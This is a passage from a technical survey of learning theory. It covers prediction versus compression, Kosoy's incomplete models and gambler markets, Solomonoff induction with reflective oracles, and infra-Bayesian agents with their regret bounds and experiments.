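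The proof that compression gives prediction is short, because the expected code length exceeds the entropy by exactly the KL divergence between the true distribution and the predictor's. To show that prediction gives compression, Hirahara and Nanashima use arithmetic coding, which turns predicted probabilities into a code. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and, for each bit of the sequence, multiplies the interval's width by that bit's predicted probability. A sequence with a predicted probability of 1/1,024 ends with an interval of that width, which takes about ten bits to specify.

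The predictor runs in polynomial time only because its block length is constant. For an accuracy of 0.1, the proof sets the block length to 400 million bits, and the number of programs to try is exponential in this length. Hirahara and Nanashima acknowledge that the algorithm may be too slow to be practical. They ask whether another algorithm could combine its guarantee with the practical performance of large language models.

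The theorem also gives no guarantee if no efficient predictor comes close to the truth, as with hard-core bits. Sequences that are only partly predictable need a different kind of guarantee, which the next section covers.

### Agnostic learning and longer blocks

Hirahara and Nanashima assume that a machine with a short description generates the data, and they left open whether agnostic learning reduces to this kind of prediction. Goldberg and colleagues give a reduction for examples that an efficient program can generate, building on a 2010 result by David Xiao. The learner builds a sampler that imitates the pairs of questions and answers. Given a new question, it looks for random bits that make the sampler produce that question and reads off the paired answer. It repeats this many times and takes the majority answer. Finding these bits means inverting the sampler, so this method also requires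 that one-way functions don't exist.

Theorem 2.3 covers single bits and blocks of constant length. Extending it to blocks of any length n is an open problem. Predicting a long block one bit at a time isn't enough, because the errors can add up. For example, an error of 0.01 per bit can make the prediction for a whole block of 100 bits useless.

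## Incomplete models: forecasting when no hypothesis covers the whole environment

The guarantees in the previous section assume that a machine with a short description generates the whole sequence, or that an efficient algorithm can predict nearly all of it. A forecasting problem is realizable if the true source of the data is among the forecaster's hypotheses. Kosoy (2017) argues in *Forecasting using incomplete models* that realizability is often an unrealistic assumption, because a forecaster always needs more computing power than any of its hypotheses. For example, a laptop that forecasts the traffic on a network of a million similar laptops cannot use a hypothesis that simulates all of them.

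Some forecasting methods make no assumption about the source of the data and guarantee only that the forecaster does about as well as its best hypothesis. These guarantees usually cover only short-term forecasts, because long-term ones provide too little data to learn from. Kosoy's intermediate position is that the environment may be too complex to model but may still have simple features, which a good forecaster should learn.

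### A sequence with half a pattern

In a sequence of bits such as 00 11 11 00 11, the first bit of each pair is arbitrary and the second repeats it. A child would soon predict the second bit of each pair, but Solomonoff's guarantee doesn't apply unless some program, perhaps using coin tosses, generates the first bits too. Similarly, in classification, a simple rule may connect images of letters to their labels even if no simple rule generates the images.

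*Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) showed that whether Solomonoff's predictor learns such a pattern depends on whether the predictor is normalised. The predictor gives each string x a weight M(x), the probability that a program made of random bits prints output beginning with x. Some programs print x and then halt or run forever without printing anything else, so the weights of x0 and x1 add up to less than the weight of x. Suppose x has weight 0.010, x0 has 0.006 and x1 has 0.003. The unnormalised predictor divides by the weight of x, so it gives the next bit a 60% chance of being 0 and a 30% chance of being 1, with 10% left over for the sequence ending there. The normalised predictor, which the previous section described, divides by 0.009, the sum of the weights of x0 and x1, and gives 67% and 33%.

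The missing probability can be large. For example, a program that contains the number n can build and print a string one bit at a time. Whenever it finds that adding a particular bit would give a string with weight above 2^(−n), it adds the other bit instead. Each step uses up more than 2^(−n) of the available weight, so the string stops growing at some z, and z0 and z1 together weigh at most 2 × 2^(−n). But z itself weighs at least about 1/n², ignoring constants, because the program prints it. For n = 20, the unnormalised predictor therefore gives a probability of less than 0.1% to the sequence continuing after z.

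Lattimore and colleagues join such strings for increasing n, then double every bit. On the resulting sequence, the probability that the unnormalised predictor assigns to the correct second bit of a pair does not converge to 1. It does stay above some positive constant, and the wrong bit's probability tends to 0 relative to it, so normalising makes the correct bit's probability converge to 1.

The proof for the normalised predictor compares the programs that print the wrong bit with those that print the right one. Stopping a program at its first violation of the rule turns it into a description of a single finite string. The descriptions of a given string have a total weight of about 2^(−K), where K is the length of the shortest one. Changing the string's last bit hardly affects K, so the descriptions of the correct string have about the same total weight. But the right bit also gets weight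 from programs that print the correct string and then continue. Along any infinite sequence, the total weight of these programs eventually exceeds 2^(−K) by any given factor, so the wrong bit's share tends to zero.

The theorem covers every rule that a program can evaluate on all histories and that makes infinitely many predictions, all of them correct. Lattimore and colleagues left open how fast the predictor learns and whether it also learns rules that give probabilities, such as "the second bit repeats the first 70% of the time".

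### Sets of distributions as hypotheses

*a simple explanation of incomplete models* uses the example of a stage magician who may switch between trick coins before each flip. Suppose the magician has to use a fair coin on every tenth flip. An ordinary hypothesis must give a probability for every flip, including the nine in every ten that we know nothing about. Instead, we can use a single hypothesis that consists of all the probability distributions over infinite sequences of flips in which every tenth flip is fair.

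Kosoy calls such a set an incomplete model. It must be convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. The forecaster doesn't assign probabilities to the members, so an incomplete model combines ordinary probability with what economists call Knightian uncertainty, for which no probabilities are available. (The next section covers agents that choose actions by their worst case over such a set.)

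Incomplete models can also describe part of a single observation. If the observations are 0, 1, 2 or 3, a model might require each one to be odd without favouring 1 or 3. Another might require each of three outcomes to have a probability of at least 10% at every step. That model fits any process seen through a sensor that outputs a random reading 30% of the time. The repeated bits are a simpler case, and machine-learning researchers have studied rules of that kind since the 1990s. They call them "sleeping experts" because each rule makes predictions only at some times.

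Kosoy's main theorem starts with a finite or countably infinite list of incomplete models. Let Mₙ be the model M after n observations, which is roughly the set of its members conditioned on those observations. Then there is a forecaster, with forecasts Fₙ, such that for every M on the list and every true distribution in M,

the distance from Fₙ to Mₙ tends to 0

with probability 1. The forecaster does not need to know which of the models are correct, and several may be correct at once. An adversary who sees the forecasts can choose the first bit of every pair, and the forecaster will still learn that the second bit repeats it.

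The distance between two forecasts is the largest difference in the expected values they give to any bounded quantity that doesn't change too sharply between similar sequences. In the example with repeated bits, Kosoy measures similarity from the present. Two sequences that differ in the next bit are at distance 1, and two that first differ ten bits after that are at distance 1/1,024. Measuring from the start of the sequence would make the theorem trivial, because all sequences that share their first n bits get close together as n grows.

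Under this measure, the probability that the bits of a pair match tends to 1 for the next pair and for the pair 50 places later. But the theorem doesn't ensure that the forecaster becomes confident about all future pairs at once. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that a Bayesian does reach this stronger kind of agreement if the prior gives the true distribution a positive probability. They called it merging of opinions.

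### Gamblers who know one fact

The proof uses a market like the logical inductor's, with a set of gamblers for each incomplete model. Each gambler bets only when the forecast violates its model, and the bet has a positive expected gain under every distribution in that model.

Suppose a model requires the next bit to be 1 with a probability between 60% and 80%. If the forecast is 50%, the gambler buys tickets that pay one unit if the bit is 1, at half a unit each. Its expected gain is at least 0.1 units per ticket, whichever probability in the range is correct. If the forecast is 90%, it sells tickets instead.

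For forecasts about whole sequences, the gambler uses the Hahn–Banach theorem, which states that a hyperplane can separate a convex set from a point at some distance from it. The hyperplane determines the bet. In the three-outcome example, each outcome must have a probability of at least 10%, so a forecast of 4%, 48% and 48% gives the first outcome too little. The gambler therefore buys tickets on the first outcome at 0.04 each, for an expected gain of at least 0.06 per ticket.

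This is why the set has to be convex. Suppose a hypothesis allowed the next bit to be 1 with probability 20% or 80%, but nothing in between. A forecast of 50% violates it, but no bet has a positive expected gain under both probabilities. The theorem still applies to such a set, but it only shows that the forecasts approach the set's mixtures, which here include 50%.

The forecaster must then find a forecast at which the gamblers together gain nothing. A bet's payoff is its payout on the actual sequence minus its expected payout under the forecast. For any bet that depends continuously on the forecast, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that some forecast gives all its probability to sequences on which the bet pays out the most. The expected payout then equals the largest possible payout, so the payoff is never positive.

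If two gamblers' models conflict, the forecast settles where their bets cancel, as with the traders in a logical inductor. The forecast moves towards the correct model as the gambler with the incorrect one runs out of money.

Kosoy gives the gamblers budgets and weights much as the logical inductor does. A forecaster dominates a gambler if, on every sequence, the gambler can't make unlimited gains without risking unlimited losses. For any countable list of gamblers, some forecaster dominates them all.

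The gamblers in the logical induction proofs often make trades that cannot lose in the end, but a gambler betting on random events can lose individual bets even when its model is correct. Kosoy therefore has each gambler bet only when its expected gain is at least a fixed fraction of the amount at risk, and only when its earlier bets are nearly settled. With one unit at risk and an expected gain of 0.1 per bet, 10,000 bets have an expected gain of 1,000 units, while chance typically changes the result by no more than about 50. In general, with probability 1, the gambler's losses stay limited, and if its stakes add up to infinity, so do its gains. Dominance rules out infinite gains, so its total stake must be finite. The gambler stakes more when the forecast is further from the model, so the forecast must approach the model.

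To keep the bets continuous, each gambler ignores violations smaller than some tolerance, so the full proof gives every model a separate gambler for each tolerance 1, ½, ⅓ and so on.

### What the market keeps and gives up

*A measure-theoretic generalization of logical induction* (Kosoy, 2017) describes a market that covers both logic and sequence forecasting. The possible worlds form a space X, which must be compact (a technical condition that the space of all bit sequences satisfies). Each day's prices are a probability distribution over X. A series of closed sets X₁ ⊇ X₂ ⊇ X₃ … replaces the deductive process, where Xₙ contains the worlds that remain possible on day n. For logic, these are the worlds that are plausible on day n in the logical inductor's sense. For forecasting, a world is an infinite sequence, and Xₙ contains the sequences that begin with the first n observations. As before,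 for any countable list of traders, some market dominates every trader on the list.

Because the prices are a distribution over worlds, they are coherent every day. The prices of φ and "not φ" always add up to exactly $1, whereas in a logical inductor the sum may only approach $1. The market can also price any quantity that varies continuously over the worlds, so expected values don't need a separate construction.

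But these results don't provide an algorithm, whereas the market of Garrabrant and colleagues is computable, though extremely slow. Kosoy ignores computation on the grounds that numerical approximations only obscure questions about information. The gamblers don't have to be efficient or even computable, and the fixed-point theorem shows that suitable prices exist without giving a way to find them. So these results describe a forecaster with unlimited computing power, even though limited computing power is the reason for using incomplete models.

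The theorem also gives no rate of convergence. As in logical induction, the construction limits how much each gambler can win. But this doesn't directly limit the number of bad forecasts, because a gambler with a correct model can have a run of bad luck of any length.

Critics of logical induction considered the lack of time bounds a more serious problem for forecasting than for logic. Kosoy replied that a stronger result was likely. For a sequence of bits, a correct incomplete model gives an interval for the probability of the next bit. Kosoy expected a bound on the total distance between the forecasts and these intervals, which would depend on the model's initial weight. Bounds of this kind are standard in online learning.

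### Hypotheses that can consult the predictor

*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) gives a bound of this form for a different forecaster, a version of Solomonoff's predictor modified so that its hypotheses can use the predictor's own forecasts.

The example of the repeated bits shows why. We want to include the hypothesis "the second bit of each pair repeats the first, and each first bit has the probability the predictor gives it". This hypothesis is complete because it gives a probability for every bit, but it adds nothing to the predictor's own forecast of the first bits. Solomonoff's original predictor has no such hypothesis, because its forecasts are uncomputable and a program can't copy them. Giving the programs an ordinary oracle, a device that answers some fixed set of uncomputable questions, doesn't help, because the best predictor for the enlarged set of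 programs is too complex for those programs to copy.

A reflective oracle avoids this by answering questions about machines that can consult the same oracle. The machines can toss coins, and each one outputs 0 or 1 after reading a history. Each question is whether a given machine, after reading a given history, outputs 1 with a probability above a given threshold p. The oracle answers "yes" if the probability is above p and "no" if it is below, but may answer randomly if it is exactly p.

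Random answers prevent contradictions. Consider a machine that queries an oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above ½, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". Any fixed answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers "yes" half the time, the machine outputs 1 with probability exactly ½, and the oracle is allowed to answer randomly in that case.

The oracle assigns output probabilities even to machines that sometimes run forever. For example, if a machine outputs 1 with a probability of 30% and 0 with a probability of 50%, and otherwise never finishes, the oracle answers all questions about it as if its probability of outputting 1 were some fixed number between 30% and 50%. Every machine therefore defines a complete probability distribution, without the missing probability that caused the unnormalised predictor to fail.

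Reflective oracles exist by Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. *Bounded oracle induction* points out that Brouwer's theorem, on which logical induction relies, is a special case of Kakutani's, so logical induction could have been derived from reflective oracles. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning an algorithm can produce guesses that converge to the oracle's answers, but without indicating how close each guess is. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) applies them to players who have to predict one another. Kusum uses that paper's construction of a universal predictor, ξ. For any machine with a description of length K, ξ gives every string at least 2^(−K) times the probability that the machine gives it, and ξ is itself the distribution of one of these machines.

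The idea predates the bound. In *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, Scott Garrabrant recalls noticing in November 2015 that Solomonoff induction with a reflective oracle could do some of what sleeping experts do. Chiang and Wyeth, in *sleeping experts in the reflective solomonoff prior*, worked this out for experts that take turns. The predictor's total loss is at most the sum of the experts' losses during their own turns, plus the description length of the experts and the switching times. They argue that the ordinary predictor has only a weak form of this property.

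### The bound on total error

Kusum's argument compares ξ with a hypothesis ν that corrects it. For the repeated bits, ν copies the forecasts of ξ for the first bit of each pair and gives a probability of 1 to the second bit repeating it. A program can compute ν from the forecasts of ξ, so ν is one of the hypotheses. If the correction takes K bits to describe, then for any sequence and any number of rounds,

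the sum of ln(ν(next bit)/ξ(next bit)) ≤ (K + C) ln 2,

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on the correction. The first bits of the pairs contribute nothing to the sum, because ν and ξ agree on them. What remains is the total log loss of ξ on the second bits.

Suppose the rule takes 20 bits to describe. The bound is 20 × 0.693 = 13.9 nats, plus 0.693 nats for every bit of C. (A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) If we ignore C, ξ can assign the correct second bit a probability of 50% or less at most 20 times in the infinite sequence, 90% or less at most 131 times, and 99% or less at most 1,379 times.

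The shortfall 1 − p is never larger than the loss −ln p, so the shortfalls also sum to at most 13.9 plus the constant. Lattimore and colleagues had asked whether such a bound holds for the normalised Solomonoff predictor.

The same method works for intervals. Let l and u be computable functions that give a lower and an upper limit for the probability that the next bit is 1, depending on the history. This time ν moves the forecast of ξ to the nearest point of the interval, or leaves it alone if it is already inside. Let dₜ be the distance that it moves in round t. If the true distribution respects the limits, then

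2 × E[d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + …] ≤ (K + C) ln 2,

where K is now the length of a program that computes both limits.

To see why, suppose the interval is from 0.6 to 0.8 and ξ's forecast is 0.5, so ν's forecast is 0.6. If the true probability is 0.7, ν's expected log loss is 0.061 nats lower than ξ's. This advantage is smallest when the true probability is 0.6, the nearest point in the interval, where it is 0.020 nats. In general, the advantage is at least the KL divergence from ν's forecast to ξ's, which by Pinsker's inequality is at least 2dₜ². In this example, that is 2 × 0.1² = 0.02. The total advantage can't exceed (K + C) ln 2, which gives the bound.

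With a 20-bit description, the expected sum of squared distances is at most 6.9, plus 0.35 for every bit of C. Ignoring C, the forecast is therefore outside the interval by more than 0.1 at most 693 times on average, and by more than 0.01 at most 69,300 times.

The bound applies to rules that give exact probabilities if the lower and upper limits are equal whenever a rule makes a prediction, and are 0 and 1 otherwise. So the reflective predictor learns that a bit repeats 70% of the time, even if the other bits follow no computable distribution. Kusum notes that this doesn't settle Lattimore and colleagues' question about the ordinary predictor.

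The bound is weaker for forecasts over longer periods. If the limits apply to some event in the next m bits, the right-hand side becomes m(K + ⌈log₂ m⌉ + C) ln 2, where K includes the description of the event and of m. With K = 20 and m = 10, the expected sum of squared distances is at most 83, plus 3.5 for each bit of C.

Another choice of ν shows that ξ is calibrated on every sequence. Suppose ξ assigns probabilities near 80% infinitely often, but 1s keep occurring noticeably more often than that. A hypothesis ν that raises these forecasts slightly would then improve on ξ's log loss by an unbounded amount, which the bound on log loss rules out. The average error on such forecasts therefore tends to zero. A logical inductor's guarantee is weaker because the answers may arrive long after the prices are set, whereas here each bit arrives before the next forecast.

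### How far this answers the demand for rates

Kusum's result has the form Kosoy expected, with the description length K in place of the model's initial weight. But it applies to ξ rather than the market of gamblers, and it covers only constraints on the next bit or the next m bits, while Kosoy's theorem covers any convex set. Like the limit on traders' winnings in logical induction, it limits the number of mistakes but not when they happen.

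The constant C could matter more than K. It depends on the predictor and on the programming language for descriptions, and Kusum doesn't estimate it. If C were 1,000 bits, the limit on violations larger than 0.1 would rise from 693 to about 35,000 for a 20-bit description. A 100-bit description would add only about 2,800 to that limit.

The more serious limitation is that no algorithm can compute the forecasts of ξ to a known accuracy. If one could, a program could use it to print, at every step, a bit to which ξ gives a probability of at most 51%. The program's rule for the next bit would always be right, yet ξ would lose at least 0.67 nats on every bit, so its total loss would exceed any bound. By the same argument, no computable forecaster can have a finite bound for every computable rule. It can have such bounds only for a smaller class of rules, much as a logical inductor resists only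 efficient traders.

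## Infra-Bayesian agents and their treatment of uncertain computations

A forecaster with incomplete models only has to bring its forecasts close to every correct model. An agent also has to choose actions, and a convex set of distributions doesn't by itself determine which action is best. In infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Appel have developed since 2020 as part of an AI alignment research programme, the agent chooses the action with the best worst case.

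### Choosing by the worst case

A credal set is a closed convex set Ψ of probability distributions. If f is a reward that depends on the outcome, the lower expectation of f is

E_Ψ[f] = the minimum of E_μ[f] over all μ in Ψ.

An agent following the maximin rule chooses the action whose reward has the highest lower expectation. Suppose action 1 pays one unit with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and action 2 pays one unit with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Their lower expectations are 0.3 and 0.4, so the agent chooses action 2. A Bayesian with a uniform prior over these ranges would also choose action 2.

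The two approaches come apart when someone else can exploit the agent's choice. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, describes two independent yes-or-no questions, each with a 50% chance of "yes". A powerful predictor, Omega, decides which one to ask. The agent may refuse to bet, or may answer and win $1.10 if right and lose $1 if wrong. A Bayesian who assumes that their answer has no influence on Omega's choice will always bet, because whichever question comes up, the better of the two answers seems to have at least a 50% chance, for an expected gain of at least 5 cents. But Omega can foresee both answers and ask a question that the Bayesian will get wrong, if there is one. The Bayesian gets both right only a quarter of the time, so the true expected result is

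¼ × $1.10 − ¾ × $1 = −$0.475.

An infra-Bayesian's credal set contains every way that Omega might choose. For any fixed pair of answers, the worst case is −$0.475, while refusing to bet is worth $0, so the infra-Bayesian refuses. This result depends on Omega being able to predict the answers. If the agent could toss a coin that Omega can't foresee, it would be right half the time whatever Omega did, and the maximin rule would recommend betting, for a gain of $0.05.

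### Updating without reversing a plan

An agent that updates its credal set in the obvious way, by conditioning each distribution in it separately, can abandon a good plan halfway through. Daniel Ellsberg's urns, well known in economics since 1961, provide an example. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball. If it is yellow, the agent wins $9. Otherwise the agent bets on red or black, and wins $9 if the bet is right.

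The best plan is to bet on black. Black and yellow balls make up two thirds of the urn, so this plan is worth exactly $6. A plan to bet on red could be worth as little as $3, if there are no yellow balls.

Now the agent learns that the ball is not yellow. If there are n black balls, the probability of red is 30/(30 + n), which lies between 1/3 and 1, and the probability of black lies between 0 and 2/3. The worst case becomes $3 for red and $0 for black, so the agent switches to red. An agent that will make this switch has a worst case of $3 from the start, instead of the $6 it would have by staying with black.

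An infradistribution prevents the reversal by keeping a record of what the agent stood to win in the cases that it has ruled out. Its elements are pairs (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution, λ is a weight and b is an offset. Such a pair gives a reward f the value λE_μ[f] + b, and the lower expectation is the smallest of these values. After observing an event L, the agent makes the change

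(λμ, b) → (λμ restricted to L, b + λ × the expected reward outside L).

In the urn, the offset is the expected reward from yellow balls, $9 × (60 − n)/90, or 6 − n/10 dollars. The agent doesn't rescale the remaining probabilities, so red contributes $3 and black contributes n/10 dollars. Betting on red is worth 3 + 6 − n/10 dollars, which is $3 in the worst case. Betting on black is worth n/10 + 6 − n/10 = 6 dollars for every n, so the agent keeps to its plan and bets on black.

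A final step shifts and rescales all the values together, which doesn't affect the choice. If the set contains only one distribution, the offset is the same for every action and the rule reduces to Bayes' rule. To stay consistent, the agent has to remember what it stood to gain or lose in events that did not happen. An observation can also increase its uncertainty. Before the draw, the probability of red was exactly 1/3, and afterwards it could be anything from 1/3 to 1.

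An agent can also have an ordinary prior over several infradistributions. If an action has a lower expectation of 0.2 under one and 0.8 under another, and each has a prior probability of ½, the action's value is 0.5. If the agent assigns no probabilities to the two infradistributions, it takes their union, and the action's value is 0.2.

### Environments that predict the agent

In Newcomb's problem, a predictor has put money in an opaque box only if it expects the agent to leave a second, transparent box behind. Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, assumes that the environment responds to the agent's actions, but the contents of the opaque box depend on the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses.

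One way to represent this is to let the infradistribution depend on the policy. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, did so with $1 in the transparent box and either $10 or nothing in the opaque one. If the agent takes only the opaque box with probability p, a predictor with accuracy α predicts this with probability

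q = (2α − 1)p + 1 − α,

and the policy is worth 10q + 1 − p dollars. With α = 0.9, always taking one box is worth $9 and always taking both is worth $2. The two are equally good at α = 0.55. In simulations, the agent chose the best policy on either side of this point. However, Aryal and colleagues gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn and no range of distributions to guard against. Any agent that compared whole policies by expected value would have done as well.

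Kosoy and Appel also represent a perfect predictor in a way that relies on the worst case. The set contains one environment for each policy the predictor might have foreseen. If the agent contradicts the prediction, the environment sends it to "Nirvana", where it receives the greatest possible reward forever. Nirvana is never the worst case, so a maximin agent values each policy by the environment in which the prediction is correct. Taking one box is then worth $10 and taking both is worth $1.

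### What an agent can learn

The simplest learning problems are bandits, named after slot machines, in which the agent chooses among the same actions in every round. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, introduced a version in which each hypothesis assigns a credal set of outcomes to every action. Later papers call it the robust bandit problem. At the start, an adversary picks the true hypothesis from a known class. In each of T rounds, the agent picks an action, the adversary picks any distribution that the true hypothesis allows for it, and the agent sees an outcome and receives a reward. Let V* be the highest lower expectation of any action under the true hypothesis. The regret is

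T × V* − the expected total reward.

The agent is thus compared with one that knows the true hypothesis but not what the adversary will do. With the two actions described earlier, V* is 0.4, so an agent that earns 0.4 a round has no regret, even if action 1 would have earned 0.7.

This standard is modest, but the stricter one of matching the best action in hindsight can be unattainable. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, cite a family of problems with several steps per episode in which regret by the stricter standard grows exponentially with the number of steps. They also point out that several hypotheses can be true at once. An agent with low regret on all of them earns at least about as much as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees.

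Matolcsi's *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* sets out the most general results. It calls a class of hypotheses learnable if some family of policies has a regret, averaged over the agent's discounted lifetime, that tends to zero on every hypothesis in the class as the agent gives more and more weight to the future. Every class of robust bandits is learnable, because the agent can repeat the action with the lowest average loss so far and try the others less and less often. The adversary may behave well for a while to mislead the agent, but it can't keep the average loss of the best action above that action's worst-case value.

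A second theorem covers environments with finitely many hidden states, where each action restricts the distribution of the next state to a credal set. A class of such environments is learnable if the agent can get from any state to any other with probability 1, whatever the adversary does. Some such condition is necessary, because an agent may be unable to undo a mistake it makes while learning. If the left button leads to permanent bliss and the right button to permanent misery under one hypothesis, and the reverse is true under another, no policy has low regret under both.

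### How quickly, and with how much computing

Learnability doesn't specify how fast an agent learns. Appel and Kosoy give rates, using an algorithm with two parts. The first part is a prediction market with one bettor for each hypothesis, much like Kosoy's market of gamblers for incomplete models. The bettors' total wealth stays constant. As a result, for a finite class of N hypotheses, the squared Hellinger distances (each distance is between 0 and 1) between the market's estimates and the true hypothesis add up to at most ln(2N/δ) with probability 1 − δ, however many rounds there are. With a thousand hypotheses and δ = 0.01, this limit is 12.2.

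Predictions can be close to a credal set and still lead to bad decisions. For example, a true hypothesis might guarantee that an action's reward is at least 0.7. If the actual reward is 0.8 and the market keeps predicting 0.9, the predictions are consistent with the hypothesis but too optimistic. Adding a "pessimistic bettor", which wins money whenever the market overestimates rewards, limits the total overestimate to the order of √T.

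The second part of the algorithm chooses actions. Its regret is at most

2T × dec(ε) + α + 2Tδ,

where α is the limit on total overestimation. The term dec(ε) is roughly the regret per round that the agent must accept from hypotheses too close to the estimate to tell apart, and ε is the square root of the limit on total squared distance divided by T. If dec(ε) shrinks like some power of ε, and a good enough estimator exists, regret grows more slowly than T by a fixed power. If dec(ε) shrinks more slowly than every power, no algorithm can achieve this.

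The theorem gives a regret bound of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, for robust linear bandits, in which the hypotheses are systems of linear constraints. It gives a bound of the same order for robust Markov decision processes with S states, A actions and H steps per episode, where the earlier bound was of order T^(2/3). If we ignore logarithmic factors and adjust for the scale of rewards, the new bound is smaller than the earlier one only after about S⁷A episodes, or 50 million for ten states and five actions.

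Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is not computationally efficient. In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak's *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* gave a polynomial-time learner for a special case, with regret also of order √T up to logarithmic factors. In this case, the actions x and outcomes y each lie in a ball, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis requires the average outcome to satisfy linear equations Cy + Bx + d = 0. For example, a hypothesis might fix one coordinate of the average outcome and leave the others to the adversary. The constraints must also not be tangent, or nearly tangent, to the outcome ball. No learner can do better than order √T, because this setting includes ordinary linear bandits.

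A simpler version of their method shows how the learner can do well without identifying the true hypothesis. The learner maintains an ellipsoid representing the combinations of action and average outcome that it considers possible. It picks the action with the best worst case within the ellipsoid, plays it n times in a row, and averages the outcomes. If the average falls outside the ellipsoid, the learner enlarges the ellipsoid to include it, which happens only about log n times. The learner never observes outcomes that the adversary never uses, but it can do well without them. The regret is of order n + T/√n. For a million rounds and n = 10,000, each term is 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

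Kosoy and Pathak also prove that several small generalisations are NP-hard. They count a learner as efficient only if its regret is at most T^(1−c) times a polynomial in the size of the problem, for some fixed c > 0. Requiring only that regret grow more slowly than T would be too weak, because a learner could postpone an exponentially long calculation until T was large enough for the calculation to count as polynomial.

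### The 2026 experiments

Aryal and colleagues built a working infra-Bayesian agent for problems with finitely many outcomes and no states. A credal set contains infinitely many distributions, but only its corners can affect a lower expectation. The update rule is linear and creates no new corners, so the program stores and updates a finite list of corners. It then compares a finite set of candidate policies.

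On four ordinary two-armed bandits, an infra-Bayesian agent with a single distribution behaved exactly like a Bayesian with the same hypotheses, as expected. In another test, the reward probabilities could change every round, between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled arm 2. It loses at most 0.3 per round compared with the better arm, which happens when arm 1 is at 0.7 and arm 2 is at 0.4. A Bayesian whose prior favours arm 1 can lose 0.5 per round, when arm 1 is at 0.3 and arm 2 is at 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent learns nothing in this test and would keep pulling arm 2 however often arm 1 did better.

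The third test was a bandit with a possible trap. One arm gave one unit of reward 70% of the time, and the other did so 30% of the time. In "risky" worlds, the arm that gave rewards more often also had a small chance of losing 1,000 units. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned ordinary probabilities to which arm was which, but none to whether the world was risky. The Bayesian agents in the table always chose the action with the highest expected reward.

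| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 99% risky | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 1% risky | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoided the losses of a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior, but in mostly safe worlds its median regret was about 100 times that of a Bayesian with the right prior. A regret of 39.6 equals the loss from pulling the worse arm 99 times. The prior had to be very wrong for the Bayesian to fail. The regret figures imply a 1% chance of catastrophe per pull, so a Bayesian who knew which arm had the higher reward would avoid that arm if they gave the risky world a probability above 4%. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their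 agent's regret still grows linearly with time.

### How weak the general guarantees are

Infra-Bayesianism was meant to guarantee good behaviour in environments that no hypothesis fully describes. Matolcsi examined how far the theorems achieve this and judged the general guarantees "pretty weak". A policy can have low regret on every hypothesis and still behave foolishly after observations that are unexpected under every hypothesis.

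Suppose an agent's hypotheses are all robust bandits. One action always gives a higher loss than the other, some observations also add loss, and the agent's actions don't affect the observations. A policy that plays the worse action for as long as good and bad observations strictly alternate still has low regret on every hypothesis. An adversary who could reliably produce the alternation could also produce a bad observation every time, which would hurt the agent more. So the worst case never includes the alternation, and the policy's behaviour there doesn't increase its regret. But a real environment could easily produce alternating observations.

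A larger class of hypotheses helps. Suppose bad observations come exactly at the square-free positions, those not divisible by 4, 9, 25 or any other square above 1. A fairly simple hypothesis says that observations at positions divisible by 4 or 9 are good and leaves the other 66.7% of positions open. Square-free numbers make up 60.8% of positions, so an adversary bound by this hypothesis would forgo bad observations at only 6% of positions by producing the square-free pattern. It would do so if the pattern made the agent play the worse action every time. A policy with that weakness therefore has high regret on this hypothesis. An ordinary learner whose hypotheses are finite-state environments lacks this protection, because none of them makes the square-free sequence likely.

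Matolcsi worries mainly about unexplained good luck. An agent has learned that touching a hot stove burns its hand, and it assumes the worst about everything else. It then finds a coin worth more to it than an unburnt hand. No adversary would have allowed this, so none of the agent's hypotheses fits, and the theorem doesn't rule out its touching the stove. Hypotheses such as "everything else costs at most c on average" might help, but they have to specify a period for the average. An environment with ever longer runs of good and bad luck violates the bound for every fixed period, and the definition of learnability doesn't allow a hypothesis to refer to the agent's lifetime.

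The later regret bounds give rates, and in one case a running time, which these general theorems lack. They do not show which hypotheses an agent needs to behave sensibly in the real world. Kosoy has said that a feasible and sufficiently rich class of hypotheses should exist, since that would be the simplest explanation for the success of deep learning, but has only speculated about what it looks like.

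A commenter on Gelb's article questioned whether the complexity of the world is an obstacle. Suppose a learner must work out whether an unknown function gives the size of each network's largest clique or the size of its largest set of points with no links between them. Both are infeasible to compute in general, but the learner can tell which one the function gives by querying it once on a network whose n points are all linked to each other. The answer is n if the function gives the clique size and 1 otherwise. Someone replied that the example is valid but such cases are contrived, and that it is very unlikely that any class of hypotheses is practical to write down, feasible to learn, and contains an exact description of the universe.

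### Running programs as actions

Nothing so far specifies what an agent should believe about a calculation it hasn't done. The abstract theory, like Bayesian theory, ignores how much computation reasoning takes. Some cases, however, need no special treatment. One objection to infra-Bayesianism was that an agent would treat anything it doesn't understand as malicious. Kosoy replied that the agent has a prior over hypotheses, some of which give exact probabilities, and that pseudorandom bits look random to an infra-Bayesian with limited computing power.

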